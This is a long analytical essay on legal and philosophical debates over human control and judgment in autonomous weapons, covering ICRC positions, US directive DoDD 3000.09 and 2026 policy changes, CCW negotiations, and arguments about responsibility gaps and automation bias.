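If Sari is right, nobody can finish verifying targets when switching on a weapon that will find its own. Nor can anyone judge proportionality at that point, because that requires weighing civilian harm against the value of a target nobody has yet identified. *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2025), a position paper by the International Committee of the Red Cross, treats context-specific human assessments as a legal requirement. But on Sari's account, the Red Cross expects the operator to finish verifying before launch, which is impossible with a weapon that finds its own targets.

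This only partly supports the campaigners' case. Sari divides verification into gathering information, assessing its reliability, deciding the object's legal status, and identifying the particular object, and he examines how operators and machines might share these tasks. So a duty that continues after launch doesn't necessarily require a person to perform every part of it. To get to step 5, the campaigners have to show that machines can't do the parts that remain after launch well enough, or shouldn't do them at all.

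How much is left to judge after launch depends mostly on the place and the target. According to the ICRC's 2026 edition, militaries already use autonomous weapons against missiles, radars and warships, generally where there are no civilians and often under supervision. When a commander sends a weapon after warships in an empty stretch of sea, little is left to judge except whether the object is the right kind of ship. In a town, nearly everything that matters legally may change between launch and attack. The ICRC warns that states are loosening the limits on where they use these weapons and against which targets.

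Roff and Moyes have a better formulation than "at the time of the attack". They want a person to start the attack while the information behind the decision is still relevant, which could be for a fraction of a second or for days. That standard would allow the artillery shell with its small search area. A weapon that searches a populated region for hours would be much harder to justify under it, and harder still if the weapon uses a learned system and the commander can't predict what it will identify as a target.

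Roff and Moyes concede that the law doesn't settle how large an area or how long a period one "attack" can cover, which weakens the formulation. A state could describe a whole day's hunt for tanks across a province as a single attack and claim that a person had approved it. Roff and Moyes want to require human control partly to stop states from stretching the word this way.

### Two versions from 2026

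DiNapoli uses the phrase "meaningful human control" for a different purpose. He argues that the Defense Department should adopt it and stop talking about loops, partly because general-purpose AI does so many tasks that nobody can say which loop matters.

He also wants the standard to apply earlier in the process than the weapons directive does. In a 2020 exercise, the US military tested three linked systems. TITAN combined data from many sources, Prometheus recognised threats in the data and produced coordinates, and FIRESTORM matched targets with weapons. None of them is a weapon, so the directive doesn't cover them. Under the directive, a person could therefore count as choosing the target even if software had done nearly all the work of finding it.

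DiNapoli considers control meaningful if a person can "understand and shape" what the system does. In his example, an analyst asks an AI platform for ten priority targets. However carefully she words the request, she has no meaningful control if the platform's developers don't understand how it arrives at its answers.

But he doesn't ask for a decision on every attack. People can exercise control as designers and testers, as operators or as supervisors, and more control in one role can make up for less in another. He rejects the requirement that somebody be able to intervene because he considers it too narrow and contrary to what states already do. In his view, a person overseeing a swarm has control if she learns that some drones have acted against her intent and can correct them. Correcting the drones doesn't help anyone they have already hit, which is why ICRAC wants people to deliberate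 before an attack.

One of DiNapoli's examples supports ICRAC's position better than his own. An autonomous Reaper drone follows a group of enemy fighters through a crowded city. It waits until they turn into a quieter street and then fires, killing them and several civilians. DiNapoli supposes that the strike was lawful, because the harm wasn't excessive and the drone took precautions. But there would have been no civilians one block further on, and a human operator might have waited until the fighters got there.

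DiNapoli uses the example to argue that the law permits some killings that a decent person would avoid. His argument would hold even if machines applied the law well, and he expects AI to outperform people at parts of it. Only somebody watching at the time could have decided to wait for this group. Testers could add a rule about waiting for a clear street, but they would have to think of the situation beforehand.

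Holland Michel (2026), in *Outdated language obscures the risks of autonomous weapons*, calls for "mindful" rather than "meaningful" human control. He writes that control can't be "having a kill-switch that you'll never touch". In his view, "meaningful" has come to mean equipment and procedures, such as a means of intervening and an accountable chain of command, which an operator can have without ever using.

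The supervisor of a welding cell may go for months without pressing the stop button because nothing has gone wrong, so an unused switch isn't always a bad sign. Holland Michel cares whether the person was paying attention and would have pressed it if something had gone wrong. A mindful operator is present and undistracted, considers the wider situation, and notices when tiredness or prejudice may be affecting a decision. Nobody can do this in a rush, so his standard would exclude most short veto windows, much as Sharkey's does.

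He calls mindfulness "measurable", which seems optimistic, because investigators can check whether a weapon had a switch far more easily than whether its operator was paying attention. He suggests, more convincingly, that the weapon's interface could block an attack until the user has checked other sources for civilians near the target. A log would record whether the user made the check, though not how carefully.

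### Is the phrase too vague?

Governments and lawyers have complained almost from the start that "meaningful human control" is vague. Crootof (2016), in *A Meaningful Floor for "Meaningful Human Control"*, imagines three states that all endorse it. One takes it to require a human in the loop, another accepts a human on the loop, and the third accepts a human out of the loop because people wrote the program. Amoroso and Tamburrini (2019), who favour different rules for different weapons, called the requirement "little more than an empty box".

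The meaning of "meaningful human control" has become somewhat clearer since then. The Lieber Institute's *How Meaningful is "Meaningful Human Control" in LAWS Regulation?* (2025) lists the elements that states gave the UN Secretary-General for a 2024 report. People should have enough information about the weapon and its surroundings, exercise the judgment that the law requires, limit the targets, area, duration and scale of an attack, and be able to change the weapon's mission or switch it off.

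Masoud Zamani, who wrote the Lieber Institute's article, still finds the standard unclear. For example, the list doesn't distinguish between kinds of weapon, and a munition that can't return after launch is hard to fit under a duty to interrupt. He thinks the idea works better as a framework for reviewing weapons than as a battlefield instruction. The United States, which prefers the term "judgment" to "control", says no single level of human judgment suits every situation.

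Defenders reply that the vagueness was useful. Article 36 (2016) said it had always offered the phrase to structure a debate, not to conclude it. Crootof points out that states often agree on a loose principle and work out its content later, as they did with the right to life. The law of war already contains loose terms such as "feasible precautions". But she argues that no state should interpret human control in a way that weakens existing protections for civilians.

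The phrase helped keep states talking. Governments that disagreed about a ban could all say they supported human control, and by August 2026 the ICRC judged the draft text from the UN talks a sufficient basis for negotiating a treaty. Holland Michel, however, thinks that arguing over the word "meaningful" is a major reason more than a dozen years of talks have produced no common rules.

Both may be right, since the same phrase can let everyone join a discussion and avoid a decision. The comparison with "feasible precautions" is also too generous to "meaningful human control". Armies disagree about which precautions are feasible in a given attack, but agree that the people planning it have to take some. States disagree about whether meaningful human control requires anyone to consider the particular attack at all, or whether people can do enough beforehand by choosing the weapon's limits,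 testing it and deciding where to send it.

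## The case for control through planning, design and command

Many officers, engineers and government lawyers think a weapon that picks its own targets is still a tool. In their view, people can exercise enough control over it beforehand, when they write its software, test it, plan its mission and order its launch. If people do this work well, it matters much less whether anyone is watching at the moment of attack.

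### Software as a decision made earlier

The legal scholar Tim McFarland made the boldest version of this case in 2018, on a blog that the ICRC hosts without endorsing its contents. Under the heading "Autonomous control is human control", he argued that an autonomous weapon is controlled by a computer that just runs instructions people wrote. Those instructions determine when the weapon attacks and how it responds to changes around it, so in his view nobody has handed a decision over to a machine. He argued that the commander instead chooses between a decision that a person makes during the attack and a decision process that people defined earlier and a machine carries out.

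McFarland accepts that the nature of the human decision may change. An operator might still select each target, or make only a broad, "more policy-like" decision and leave the software to apply it to individual targets. In both cases the law binds the people, who may use the weapon only as far as they can show that it will stay within legal limits. This requires a person in or on the loop only in some cases.

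He also separates control from other reasons for involving people, such as the dignity of those killed or the worry that wars without soldiers are too easy to start. He thinks that if these reasons are persuasive, states could require human involvement for its own sake without calling it control. This seems right, since someone could believe that a weapon does exactly what its commander wants and still think a person should decide who dies.

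The argument works best for rules that people wrote by hand. An engineer who programs a weapon to dive at any radar with a certain signal has decided what counts as a target. When a program learns to recognise tanks, engineers choose the example pictures, the training method and an acceptable error rate, but nobody chooses the pattern of pixels that the program comes to treat as a tank. McFarland answers that people wrote the learning process too. That makes them responsible for the process, but it hardly means they decided which objects the weapon would attack.

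Readers of the blog raised much the same point. One couldn't see how programmers still had control once the machine had learned something they had not anticipated. The reply was that developers would have to restrict what the weapon could learn and verify the result like any other software. It left open whether lawyers would have to review the weapon each time it learned something significant, or could review the learning process once. The question matters because testers can examine the program soldiers will use only if engineers freeze it after training. A weapon that keeps learning in the field will have changed since it was tested.

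### The wider loop

Two bodies that advise the Dutch government, the Advisory Council on International Affairs and the Advisory Committee on Issues of Public International Law, offered a more practical version in *Autonomous Weapon Systems: The Need for Meaningful Human Control* (2015). They located human control in a "wider loop", meaning the whole targeting process, from the choice of target to the commander's decision to deploy the weapon. They thought such control could be meaningful even if nobody could stop the attack after launch. The Dutch government adopted the idea and defended it in the CCW talks.

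Merel Ekelhof, a Dutch legal researcher, makes this case in *Moving Beyond Semantics on Autonomous Weapons* (2019) with the example of an F-16 pilot flying a mission that other people planned. The pilot may release a satellite-guided bomb without seeing the target building, and couldn't judge from the cockpit whether the expected civilian harm was excessive. This pilot has rather little control by the standard that campaigners set for operators. Ekelhof concludes that a debate about one operator and one weapon leaves out most of the control that armed forces exercise.

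Her example is a problem for anyone who wants one person to understand and decide everything about an attack. But it shows only that many people can share control, and the wider loop also requires that they can all finish their work before launch. The F-16's planners have picked out one building, and headquarters can usually still call the pilot back.

### Judgment at each stage

Just Security's *Embedded Human Judgment in the Age of Autonomous Weapons* extends human control back to the design stage and divides it among designers, commanders and operators. Designers choose the learning method, the training data and what the operator sees on the screen. Unrepresentative data can make a weapon systematically misidentify targets, so this seemingly technical choice affects whether the weapon's use can comply with the rule of distinction. If lawyers aren't involved from the start, engineers settle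 legal questions without meaning to.

Commanders decide whether to use the weapon, and limit where, for how long and against what it can be used. They also train units and monitor the weapon after updates. Operators guide the weapon, observe it and stop it if necessary, but the essay suggests that in some ways they have the least control, because they tire, face too much information and can't match the machine's speed. A limit that a commander sets in advance may be more effective than a last-minute intervention.

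The essay admits that commanders rarely know everything about how a system will perform or how its surroundings may change, and that no testing can predict every outcome against an enemy who adapts. It proposes telling commanders more about the risks. It says they don't need to write code, just as they don't need to understand the physics of bullets. The comparison doesn't fit learned systems as well. Experts can tell a commander how far a bullet travels because bullets behave the same way every time. But a commander using a trained program needs to know when it will mistake something else for a tank, and even the experts may not know that.

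None of this establishes how much judgment is enough. The philosophers Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven proposed a test in *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (2018). They started from John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza's theory of moral responsibility, in which people control an action if it comes from a process that responds to reasons and is truly their own. For machines, this becomes two conditions:

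1. **Tracking.** The system responds to the relevant moral reasons of the people who design and deploy it, and to the facts that bear on those reasons.
2. **Tracing.** At least one person involved in designing or using the system understands what it can do and what effects it may have, and understands that others may hold them morally responsible for the outcome.

Neither the tracking condition nor the tracing condition requires a stop button or a supervisor, so a system could meet both with nobody watching. It could also fail both while a person has a finger on the trigger. The person pressing the button in the closed room fails the tracing condition because they do not understand the weapon. The Patriot battery that shot down a British Tornado failed the tracking condition because its crew's reasons for sparing a friendly aircraft did not affect what the battery did.

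Tracking is the harder condition to check because it concerns how a system would behave if the facts were different. Testers therefore have to try the system in many situations that have not yet occurred. It is also unclear which reasons count when those of the designer, the commander and the law conflict. Even so, the two conditions improve on a list of the people involved, because a weapon can involve many people and still not meet them.

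### "Judgment" in US policy

According to the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer*, the "appropriate levels of human judgment" in the US directive require broad human involvement in deciding how, when, where and why to use a weapon, but don't require anyone to steer it by hand. This is the American version of the wider loop, and it is the main reason the US avoids the word "control".

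According to the Lieber Institute's *Human Responsibility Retained* (2026), US diplomats argue that the appropriate level of human involvement can differ even between functions of a single weapon. A system defending against drones during a heavy attack may need less live human input than a munition circling over a city. The diplomats also argue that the law of war already requires human judgment where it matters, and that fixed rules would handicap the United States against enemies who ignore them.

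In March 2026 the US delegation rejected "human control" in the CCW's draft text and proposed "good faith human judgement and care" instead. Unlike "control", the proposed wording describes only how a person behaves, not how that person is related to what happens. A commander can judge carefully and in good faith and still launch a weapon that does something quite different from what they intended.

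The U.S. Department of Defense's *DoDD 3000.09 ("Autonomy in weapon systems")* (2023) requires testing to give "sufficient confidence" that a weapon will work as expected against an enemy who takes countermeasures, and will stay within the time and area its commander intended. Three senior officials must approve most autonomous weapons before formal development, and three must do so again before fielding. If the algorithms, targets, surroundings or expected countermeasures change substantially, the weapon needs another review. Operator-supervised defences that protect crewed ships or bases from sudden or massed attacks are exempt from these reviews if they fire only at objects.

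Most of the directive sets out duties for designers, testers and senior officials. An official told Breaking Defense in 2023 that it "does not prohibit the development of any particular weapon system". Human Rights Watch (2023) criticized the new version for keeping the old one's ambiguous phrase about judgment.

The directive also leaves out the targeting software that DiNapoli worried about. *Defining Autonomy*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, proposes treating the kill chain itself as a weapon system.

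### The 2026 changes

On 9 January 2026 Pete Hegseth, the Defense Secretary, issued a memo on speeding up the military's use of AI. It told the department to require suppliers to accept "any lawful use" of their models, a demand that led to the department's dispute with the AI company Anthropic. Human Rights Watch's *US Military’s Dangerous Slide Toward Fully Autonomous Killing* (2026) says the memo "apparently removed" the requirement of appropriate human judgment.

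This reading is probably too strong, because US diplomats were still relying on the phrase in Geneva in March. That summer, *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (Liang, 2026) described the requirement as already established in the directive. But Liang thought the memo implied that the department would reassess its earlier restraints, which partly supports the worry behind Human Rights Watch's claim.

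In NOTUS's *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate*, a Defense Department official said that, under the directive, a human operator "has always been in the loop when using autonomous capabilities". In the usual sense of "in the loop", this can't be right, because the directive sets out how to approve weapons that attack without an operator's decision. The claim is true only if the phrase also covers the person who switches the weapon on.

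In June, the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) ordered an update of the directive within 90 days and a review every year, so parts of the 2023 wording may change. Its instructions for the update mention the chain of command but not human judgment. The memorandum also calls for AI systems to be "controllable", which it defines as the ability to monitor a system's operation and outcomes and take corrective action. This resembles an industrial supervisor's job, and it would allow correction after a strike.

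Democratic senator Gallego (2026) wrote to Hegseth with concerns about any revision that would shorten testing or limit commanders' ability to exercise judgment. Horowitz, who oversaw the 2023 update, told NOTUS he was less worried because he trusts the military to want weapons that work reliably. He would still like Congress to write the human role into law.

A Senate committee's draft defence bill, whose prospects were uncertain, would require control that goes well beyond planning and design. It keeps "appropriate levels of human judgment" and, as Liang describes, also requires that operators be able to supervise the weapon, intervene and take manual control, with records of how it selected targets. Harpy would have trouble meeting these requirements because nobody can call it back.

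Control through design and testing depends on designers and testers doing their jobs. *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (Eisner, 2026) describes an October report by a congressional watchdog that surveyed AI projects, including target-recognition weapons. Officials said in the report that AI weapons and other projects don't always closely follow the Pentagon's own guidelines. According to Liang, the Pentagon's budget request would cut the office that oversees operational testing by two-thirds. This is awkward for defenders of the directive, which relies on testing to replace much of what an operator would otherwise check during the attack.

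Hegseth also plans an Autonomous Warfare Command, which would bring the military's scattered drone programmes under one headquarters by October 2027 if Congress authorises it. It could be a good place to exercise the control this view describes, through training and doctrine. But the mission statement reported in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026) is about building unmanned forces quickly and cheaply.

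### A plan that is hours old

Suppose surveillance at five in the morning shows tanks and no civilians on a 20-kilometre stretch of road. At six, a commander sends a drone trained to recognise tanks to search the stretch for up to three hours. Jamming cuts the radio link soon after launch. At a quarter to nine the drone finds a tank, which is now parked among families who fled a village that morning. Someone walking at five kilometres an hour could have covered nearly the whole stretch since the surveillance flight.

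Everyone in the wider loop did their job. Engineers tested the drone, lawyers reviewed it, and the commander weighed the risk to civilians and limited the area and time. The directive's rule about breaking off an attack doesn't help, because the drone is in the permitted area at a permitted time and has detected a real tank. The directive also mentions "other relevant environmental and operational constraints", but that helps only if somebody made the absence of civilians a constraint and the drone can detect civilians.

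Defenders of the view can point out that ordinary air strikes also rely on old plans. But the age of the last human check is what matters, and it can be very different from the age of the plan. A pilot's plan may be three days old while the latest report on the target is ten minutes old, whereas the drone's plan and latest report are both nearly four hours old.

They can also say that the commander planned badly and should have allowed half an hour instead of three hours, or ordered the drone not to fire near people. That reply is fair, and it leads towards strict limits on where and when such weapons may operate, which the ICRC favours. But in making it, they also concede that the commander was guessing what the road would look like later in the morning.

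The case is clearer under Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven's conditions. The drone could meet the tracing condition if the commander understood its limitations and knew they would be held responsible for launching it, though it is harder to say whether anyone could fairly be blamed for a strike that nobody foresaw. The drone fails the tracking condition because the commander's reasons for sparing families have no effect on what it does. Engineers might fix this by giving it a reliable way to detect people, without restoring the radio link. This version of the view is therefore stricter than the wider loop, and it also shows what went wrong.

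Human planners can make the same kind of mistake with non-autonomous weapons. According to NOTUS, early in the war in Iran US forces mistakenly struck a girls' school that was labelled as a military facility, reportedly because the data were out of date. Having many people involved in a strike gives little protection if they all rely on the same outdated record.

### Does the wider loop exclude anything?

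If the loop includes the programmer, it seems to exclude no autonomous weapon, because every program has a programmer. By the same reasoning, even a landmine would be under human control, since an engineer chose the pressure that sets it off and a soldier chose where to bury it. Article 36 raised this objection to the British promise of human control, and a reader of McFarland's post asked what was "meaningful" about such control.

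McFarland's test for meaningful human control is whether the people involved have taken whatever human or technical measures are necessary to make sure that the operation fits the commander's intent and the law. This test does exclude weapons that nobody can show to behave as intended.

However, it turns the question of control into one of reliability. A weapon that always hit the right target would count as fully controlled, even if nobody had thought about the people it killed. Somebody who cares only about results can accept this, but those who want a person to weigh each attack can fairly object that McFarland has answered a different question.

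The wider loop can exclude more weapons and missions than its critics allow if each stage includes a requirement that a real weapon or mission could fail. The directive includes several such requirements, among them tests and approval by senior officials. The Just Security essay likewise asks states to specify where, when and by whom people exercise judgment. The programmer's contribution is limited because she may have finished her work years before the war and can't have known anything about this road. For the loop to do what the law requires of an attacker, somebody in it has to know about the place and time of the attack.

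### Attempts to combine the two views

The CCW's draft text requires "context-appropriate human judgment and control", a phrase meant to satisfy both camps. People can exercise judgment while planning, whereas "control" suggests involvement that continues into the attack. "Context-appropriate" allows the amount of each to differ between a radar-hunting weapon at sea and a drone over a town. In March 2026 more than 70 states supported a binding standard of this kind, or one of "meaningful human control", that would apply from design through to use. But a state could accept the draft's wording and still deny that any context requires a human decision during the attack. The United States would not accept the word "control" even with the qualifier.

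The Lieber Institute's *Unity in Principle, Variation in Practice* (2026) describes how European governments combine the two in different proportions. Germany wants both "control in design" and "control in use", and holds that people must make life-and-death decisions. France would ban weapons that operate completely outside human control and a responsible chain of command. It accepts "partially autonomous" weapons if people have enough control throughout the weapon's life cycle, including when they program it and set the limits of its mission. Britain asks for "context-appropriate human involvement", which is close to the American position. The Netherlands also prefers a flexible standard.

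Countries that buy their software abroad find it particularly hard to exercise control through design. Europe's main fighter programmes rely heavily on American cloud services and on American algorithms for combining sensor data. On this view, control begins at the design stage, so a government that didn't choose the training data and can't inspect the algorithms has lost much of its control from the start.

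After the US and Chinese presidents met in November 2026, China's account of the talks said that the two countries should keep AI "always under human control" (Catherine Thorbecke, *The AI arms race has a new front*, December 2026). Scott Bessent, the US Treasury Secretary, said the leaders had agreed that humans must always be involved in military decisions made with AI, but no written statement released after the talks included that agreement (Voice of America, *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI...*, November 2026). China's wording and Bessent's are both compatible with the widest loop, since a commander who launches Harpy is involved in a military decision. In 2018, China had also told the CCW that it understood lethal autonomous weapons as, among other things, systems that nobody can stop once they have started, which excludes many weapons.

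The CCW's Review Conference ended the same month without choosing between the models. Løvold (2026) reports in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* that delegates began with a proposal to negotiate a binding protocol and finished, early on 21 November, with a mandate to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument". The words "prohibitions and restrictions" were removed during the last night. An earlier draft called for the new text mainly to "clarify" or "codify" existing law and to add new rules only "where necessary".

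In that last dispute, the United States and Russia maintain that existing law is sufficient. If they are right, states can go on meeting it through weapons reviews, planning and command, and each can decide for itself when an attack needs a further human check. A new rule could require that check at the time of the attack, at least where civilians may be present. The mandate allows either outcome, but the experts work by consensus, so any one state can block such a rule.

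## The case against treating advanced weapons as supervised tools

Campaigners who want a human to decide on every attack and officials who rely on planning and testing both assume that the weapon is a tool that somebody uses. Some sociologists, philosophers and lawyers reject that assumption. They think nobody has the control over an advanced weapon that rules based on the tool model are meant to ensure, no matter at what stage the rules involve a person.

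The political theorist Elke Schwarz, in *Autonomous weapons systems, Artificial Intelligence and the problem of meaningful human control*, calls the assumption "instrumentalist". She accepts that it is reasonable for a rifle or a tank but finds it much less convincing for a system designed to act independently of its user.

### Where is the supervisor?

The supervisor of a welding cell stands outside the fence. If the panel shows that a car body is in place, the supervisor can look through the fence and check.

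A fighter pilot often has to rely on software to identify targets. In *Killer Robots*, the philosopher Robert Sparrow (2007) describes research on cockpit software that interprets data from radar and other sensors and displays icons showing what each object probably is, whether it is friendly and how much of a threat it poses. The pilot still decides whether to fire, but bases that decision on the software's interpretation. If the software labels an airliner as a bomber, even a careful pilot may shoot it down. Sparrow concludes that giving a person the final decision doesn't settle who is responsible, because that decision depends on earlier ones the machine made.

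Weber and Suchman generalize from cases like this in *Human–machine autonomies* (2016), arguing that autonomy belongs to a particular arrangement of people and technology rather than to a person or machine alone. The arrangement makes some actions possible and others impossible, so they argue for examining how much room it leaves, as a whole, for people to act responsibly. The same drone may leave its operator plenty of room on a quiet day and almost none during a mass attack. Suchman restates the argument in *Il/legal War* (2025).

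Bode (2025), in *Human-Machine Interaction and Human Agency in the Military Domain*, calls this "distributed agency". The capacity to choose and act arises from the interaction between people and machines, and the way they work together affects how much of it is left to each. Bode finds the older, hierarchical picture in American and British military thinking. A 2018 British paper, for example, divides work according to what people and machines each do best, much as the Fitts list did.

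The problem, according to the lawyer León Castellanos-Jankiewicz in *AI Is Killing Autonomously. Time for New Rules* (2026), is that the law of war treats each attack as the result of a distinct decision. In a swarm, exchanges among many sensors and aircraft may determine the target. A court that asks who verified the target may find that several people and programs contributed, but that none of the people considered that target.

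One reply is that armies have always divided decisions among many people. The F-16 pilot in Ekelhof's example bombs a building that others chose, and nobody concludes that the strike was out of control. Military law gives each person in the chain their own duties. *A Weapon is No Subordinate* (Spadaro, 2023) describes what those duties could be with autonomous weapons. Operators would learn how the system works, how it can malfunction and how to deactivate it. Their commander would have to understand it well enough to judge whether it can be used lawfully in the situation at hand. The commander would also have to limit where and when it operates and obtain reports on its attacks.

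This is a good answer to the objection that a decision shared by many people is nobody's decision, but a weaker one when a program makes part of the decision. An officer who delegates part of a decision to a soldier gives the soldier a duty and keeps a duty to oversee the soldier. Spadaro quotes Peter Asaro's point that nobody can delegate authority to a weapon in this way, because it is not a responsible human agent. If a program identifies which object is a fuel tank, some person must take on the duty to get that right and be in a position to fulfil it. The critics' complaint is strongest when nobody is in a position to fulfil that duty.

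Some versions of the argument also describe sensors and software as agents. Bode cautions against imagining a machine agency separate from people, since people designed the software and labelled its data. The argument about the pilot holds even if the icons have no agency of their own.

### How a fast machine changes its user

Schwarz's argument is mainly about systems in which a person still approves the attack. One of her examples is ATLAS, a US Army project meant to let ground vehicle crews acquire, identify and engage targets three times as fast as they can by hand. The software presents a list of "objects of interest" and the crew chooses from it. This is close to the second level on Sharkey's scale, which he accepts under certain conditions, but Schwarz doubts that the crew's choice would be a moral decision in any full sense.

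Schwarz takes her standard from Fischer and Ravizza's theory of responsibility, which is also the basis for the tracking and tracing conditions. But she applies it to the person, who has to see themselves as answerable to others, know enough to foresee what may happen, and reach the decision through their own reasoning. Schwarz thinks working with a fast and complicated machine undermines all three conditions.

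One problem with supervision is that people under pressure tend to accept what a computer suggests (automation bias) and come to regard the machine as the expert and themselves as novices. A study that Spadaro cites found that staff at the Dutch Ministry of Defence attributed more agency to an autonomous weapon than to a human-operated drone.

The operator also knows less about the software than she would about a human colleague. Schwarz imagines a commander whose order to kill disadvantages people with darker skin. The operator probably knows something about the commander's background and prejudices, and may have grounds to object. If software recommends the same attack because of skewed training data, she may not realize anything is wrong.

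Speed also makes supervision harder. A recommendation based on a prediction creates urgency, so stopping to think seems like wasting a chance. Norbert Wiener, the mathematician who founded cybernetics, warned in 1960 that if a machine acts faster than people do, they might not know when to switch it off until it is too late.

Schwarz fears that the long-term result will be moral "de-skilling". Operators who mostly confirm a machine's suggestions may lose the ability to judge for themselves whether to kill, and to show mercy when the rules would permit an attack. In DiNapoli's imagined Reaper strike, an operator with this ability would have waited one more block.

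Defenders of supervision can reply that armies know how to train judgment and can design equipment to protect it. Schwarz concedes that training and long experience might overcome the habit of deferring to the machine. But she argues that the machine's software needs frequent updates, so an operator who has learned how it fails may soon be working with a different version. It seems an army could manage this problem by holding the software fixed for a period and retraining crews when it changes.

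The time pressure is harder to deal with, though a faster machine doesn't have to rush its crew. If ATLAS finds a vehicle in a third of the time, the crew could use the time saved to check who is standing next to it. An interface of the kind Holland Michel proposes could even require the check. But the Army wants ATLAS so that crews can engage targets sooner, and a crew under fire will want the same. Schwarz has identified a strong pressure on people's judgment, but she hasn't shown that they can't exercise it. She gives reasons to expect de-skilling but no measurements of it.

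If Schwarz is right, her argument is also a problem for some opponents of autonomous weapons, because it applies even when a person approves every target. A treaty that banned autonomous weapons but did not restrict target-recommendation software would not address most of her concerns.

### Who answers for a strike that nobody chose?

Sparrow's argument starts from the premise that in a just war, it must be possible to hold someone responsible for each death. He considers this the least that soldiers owe their enemies. In his view, killing people without anyone accepting responsibility treats them like vermin, and their relatives are entitled to know who was responsible and why.

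He then imagines an aircraft run by sophisticated AI that deliberately bombs soldiers who have laid down their weapons. It hasn't malfunctioned. Perhaps it has calculated that guarding prisoners would cost too much. Sparrow considers three candidates for the blame:

1. **The programmer.** If the makers disclosed that the machine might attack the wrong people, the buyer accepted that risk. And if the machine learns from experience, its makers could neither predict nor control what it would do. Blaming them would be like blaming parents for what their grown-up children do.
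2. **The commander.** An officer who fires artillery is responsible for shells that land in the wrong place, and one could treat the aircraft in the same way. But the more the machine really chooses its own targets, the less fair this becomes.
3. **The machine.** To hold it responsible, people would have to be able to punish it, and Sparrow argues that punishment requires something that can suffer. Damaging a circuit board is not punishment.

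Later writers call the result a "responsibility gap". Sparrow compares using such weapons to using child soldiers, who are too independent for their commanders to fully control but don't understand enough to answer for what they do. Using these weapons is therefore unfair either to the people they kill or to the officer who takes the blame.

How far this applies to real weapons depends on what "choosing" means. Sparrow said in 2007 that existing autonomous weapons were still like artillery. The aircraft in his example acts for reasons of its own, whereas a drone that mistakes a bus for a tank has only made an error. For weapons like the drone, the artillery comparison is more accurate than he allows, except that a learned program's mistakes are harder to predict than the scatter of shells.

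In *Moral Crumple Zones*, the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish (2019) worries that the wrong person will be blamed, rather than no one. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. Elish argues that in a highly automated system, the nearest human operator can absorb the blame for a failure, protecting the technology's reputation.

Her examples include the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979. A relief valve stuck open and cooling water drained away. The control room had no direct indicator of the water level in a crucial tank, so the operators had to infer it from another tank, which stayed full. They concluded there was too much water and shut off the emergency pumps. Managers had known for weeks about trouble with the pipe where the accident began and had kept the reactor running. Even so, a *Los Angeles Times* headline two weeks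 later blamed the accident primarily on "human error".

The public doesn't always blame the operator. When the Therac-25, a computerised radiation machine, gave patients massive overdoses in the 1980s, the press blamed the computer. Elish points out that the operators there could not see the malfunction, and that the accidents became public only after months of inquiry. She studies public blame rather than legal liability, so her cases don't show that a court would convict the wrong officer. But they are a reason to be suspicious of a rule that puts a person next to a weapon mainly to have somebody to hold responsible.

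Sparrow and Elish are describing the same mismatch. One person may have too little control to deserve the blame, and may get it anyway.

The usual legal reply is that whoever launches the weapon is responsible for the launch. By Castellanos-Jankiewicz's account, Michael Schmitt, an American scholar of the law of war, argued in 2013 that those who deploy the system remain responsible for the precautions they took and for what follows. The legal scholar Kevin Jon Heller, whom Spadaro cites, argued in 2023 that critics overstate the gap in responsibility. On this view, the question is whether launching the weapon at that time and place was a crime, and nobody has to prove that the commander chose the victim.

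### The fuel tanks

Suppose a commander wants to cut off an enemy unit's fuel. She authorises a drone to attack fuel tanks in an area ten kilometres across. The drone has learned from pictures what such tanks look like, and it loses its radio link soon after launch. It finds a tank behind a petrol station and dives into it, killing four people who were sheltering behind a wall. (In July 2026, a Russian drone sent against propane tanks in Zaporizhzhia killed three civilians in much the same way.)

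Despite the deaths, the commander may have complied with the law if the fuel tank supplied the enemy and the expected civilian harm was not excessive. But suppose the attack was unlawful because the tank supplied only civilian cars and someone could easily have found that out.

The International Criminal Court generally requires "intent and knowledge", and its appeals judges have said that for future events this means virtual certainty. This commander didn't know that anyone was near the fuel tanks, whereas one who picked them because she knew that families were sheltering beside them could be guilty. Castellanos-Jankiewicz says the people behind the July strike "selected a target category, not a victim", and he thinks a commander in this position is unlikely to face prosecution.

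**Recklessness.** The commander might instead have launched the drone after test reports warned her that it takes no account of people near a target and her intelligence staff told her that residents were hiding at petrol stations. Additional Protocol I makes it a grave breach to attack civilians "wilfully", and the Red Cross's commentary on the Protocol counts recklessness as wilful. She might therefore be guilty under the Protocol but not under the International Criminal Court's stricter standard. A prosecutor would also have to answer the argument that she aimed at tanks, not people. If she was only careless, she would not meet the standard for recklessness either.

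Under the doctrine of **command responsibility**, commanders are criminally responsible if they knew or should have known about their subordinates' crimes and failed to prevent or punish them. Some lawyers have proposed treating the drone as the subordinate. Spadaro argues convincingly that this can't work. The doctrine concerns control over people, whom a commander can train, discipline and hand over to prosecutors. It also requires that the subordinate has committed a crime, which a drone can't do because it can't have a guilty mind.

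The doctrine can still apply to the commander's superiors. If she launched the drone to kill civilians and her general knew and did nothing, the general could be guilty too. But if she committed no crime because she was honestly ignorant, no one above her can be responsible under the doctrine.

That protection may not last. Spadaro explains that the first malfunction might not be anyone's crime, but that it puts the operator and the superior on notice. If the drone keeps killing people beside fuel tanks, a general who allows further attacks may become responsible for failing to prevent the crimes of whoever launches them. To avoid this, the general might have to withdraw the drone until engineers fix it.

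**State responsibility.** People who plan an attack have a duty to take feasible precautions. Breaching it isn't in itself an international crime, but the state can be responsible for the breach. This is the only one of the four routes that covers the original case of the careless but well-meaning commander, though nobody goes to prison for the breach. If the planners did everything feasible and the drone made a mistake that nobody could have expected, there may be no breach.

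So the law leaves a smaller gap than Sparrow's argument suggests. The gap consists mainly of first mistakes that no one could have foreseen and careless commanders whom no criminal court can convict. Similar gaps exist with ordinary weapons. Sparrow accepts that accidents happen in war, but he objects to weapons for which typically no one can be held responsible.

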